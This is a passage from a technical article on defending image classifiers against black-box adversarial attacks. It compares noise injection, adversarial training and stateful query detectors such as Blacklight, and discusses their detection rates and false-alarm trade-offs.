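Adding noise to the input worked better than adding it to hidden layers in both cases, although Nguyen and colleagues favour hidden layers because noise there usually worked better against score-based attacks. They also tested a defence that distorts the scores but preserves the label, which had no useful effect on SignFlip because the attack doesn't use the scores.

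RayS was more effective than the score-based attacks even when the network added noise. Its early flips change large blocks of pixels, so slight noise probably can't hide them.

Nguyen and colleagues report results for repeated queries only against score-based attacks, including the Square attack, which changes random square patches of the image. After 10,000 Square attack queries on VGG-19, accuracy was 27.1% with input noise and 58.4% with hidden-layer noise, compared with about 95% on unattacked images. When the attacker repeated each query ten times within the same total of 10,000, accuracy fell to 3.2% with input noise and 23.1% with hidden-layer noise.

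Noise also gives little protection against gradients from substitute models, which an attacker can compute without querying the defended network. Byun and colleagues tested a score-based attack that uses such gradients and found that input noise alone didn't stop it. With adversarial training added, the attack succeeded on 42.4% of images after 20,000 queries, or 16.4% excluding images the network misclassified from the start. Adversarial training moves the boundary and noise hides it, and the two seem to complement each other. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining them on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20. After 1,000 queries of the Square attack, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with hidden-layer noise alone and 77.8% with both.

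### Watching the queries

An operator can also look for signs of an attack in the stream of queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argue that defenders should do this instead of treating each query in isolation. Their detector converts every query into a short list of numbers, designed to be similar for similar pictures, and stores the list. It raises an alarm if a new query's average distance to its k nearest stored neighbours is too small.

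HopSkipJump stands out by this standard because its probes are so similar. At a distance of 1 on CIFAR-10, two of them are typically only 0.0005 apart, so the service receives hundreds of nearly identical pictures in a row. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applies the detector to attempts to make a model perform a different task, the detector can raise at most one alarm per k + 1 queries. With k = 50, an attack of 5,000 queries could set off up to 98 alarms.

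Blacklight, which Huiying Li, Shawn Shan and colleagues published in 2022, reduces the computation needed to compare a query with earlier ones. It rounds the pixel values, computes a short code from each of many overlapping stretches of pixels, and keeps a selection of these codes as the picture's fingerprint. It flags a query as suspicious if it shares many codes with an earlier one. In their tests, Blacklight detected all eight attacks they tried, often after a handful of queries.

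A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Honest users also send similar pictures, such as several shots of the same scene, and a detector may flag them as attacks. If it wrongly flags one ordinary query in 1,000, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day gets 1,000 false alarms. A stricter definition of "similar" reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, point out that designers usually settle this trade-off by trial and error. They derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of methods for comparing pictures, and analyse how the trade-off affects an attack's convergence.

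Later attacks have evaded detectors of this kind. These detectors also do not stop a perturbation that an attacker prepares entirely on a substitute model and submits once. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore propose combining their detector with a defence against such transferred perturbations, and claim only that the combination "might offer black-box robustness".
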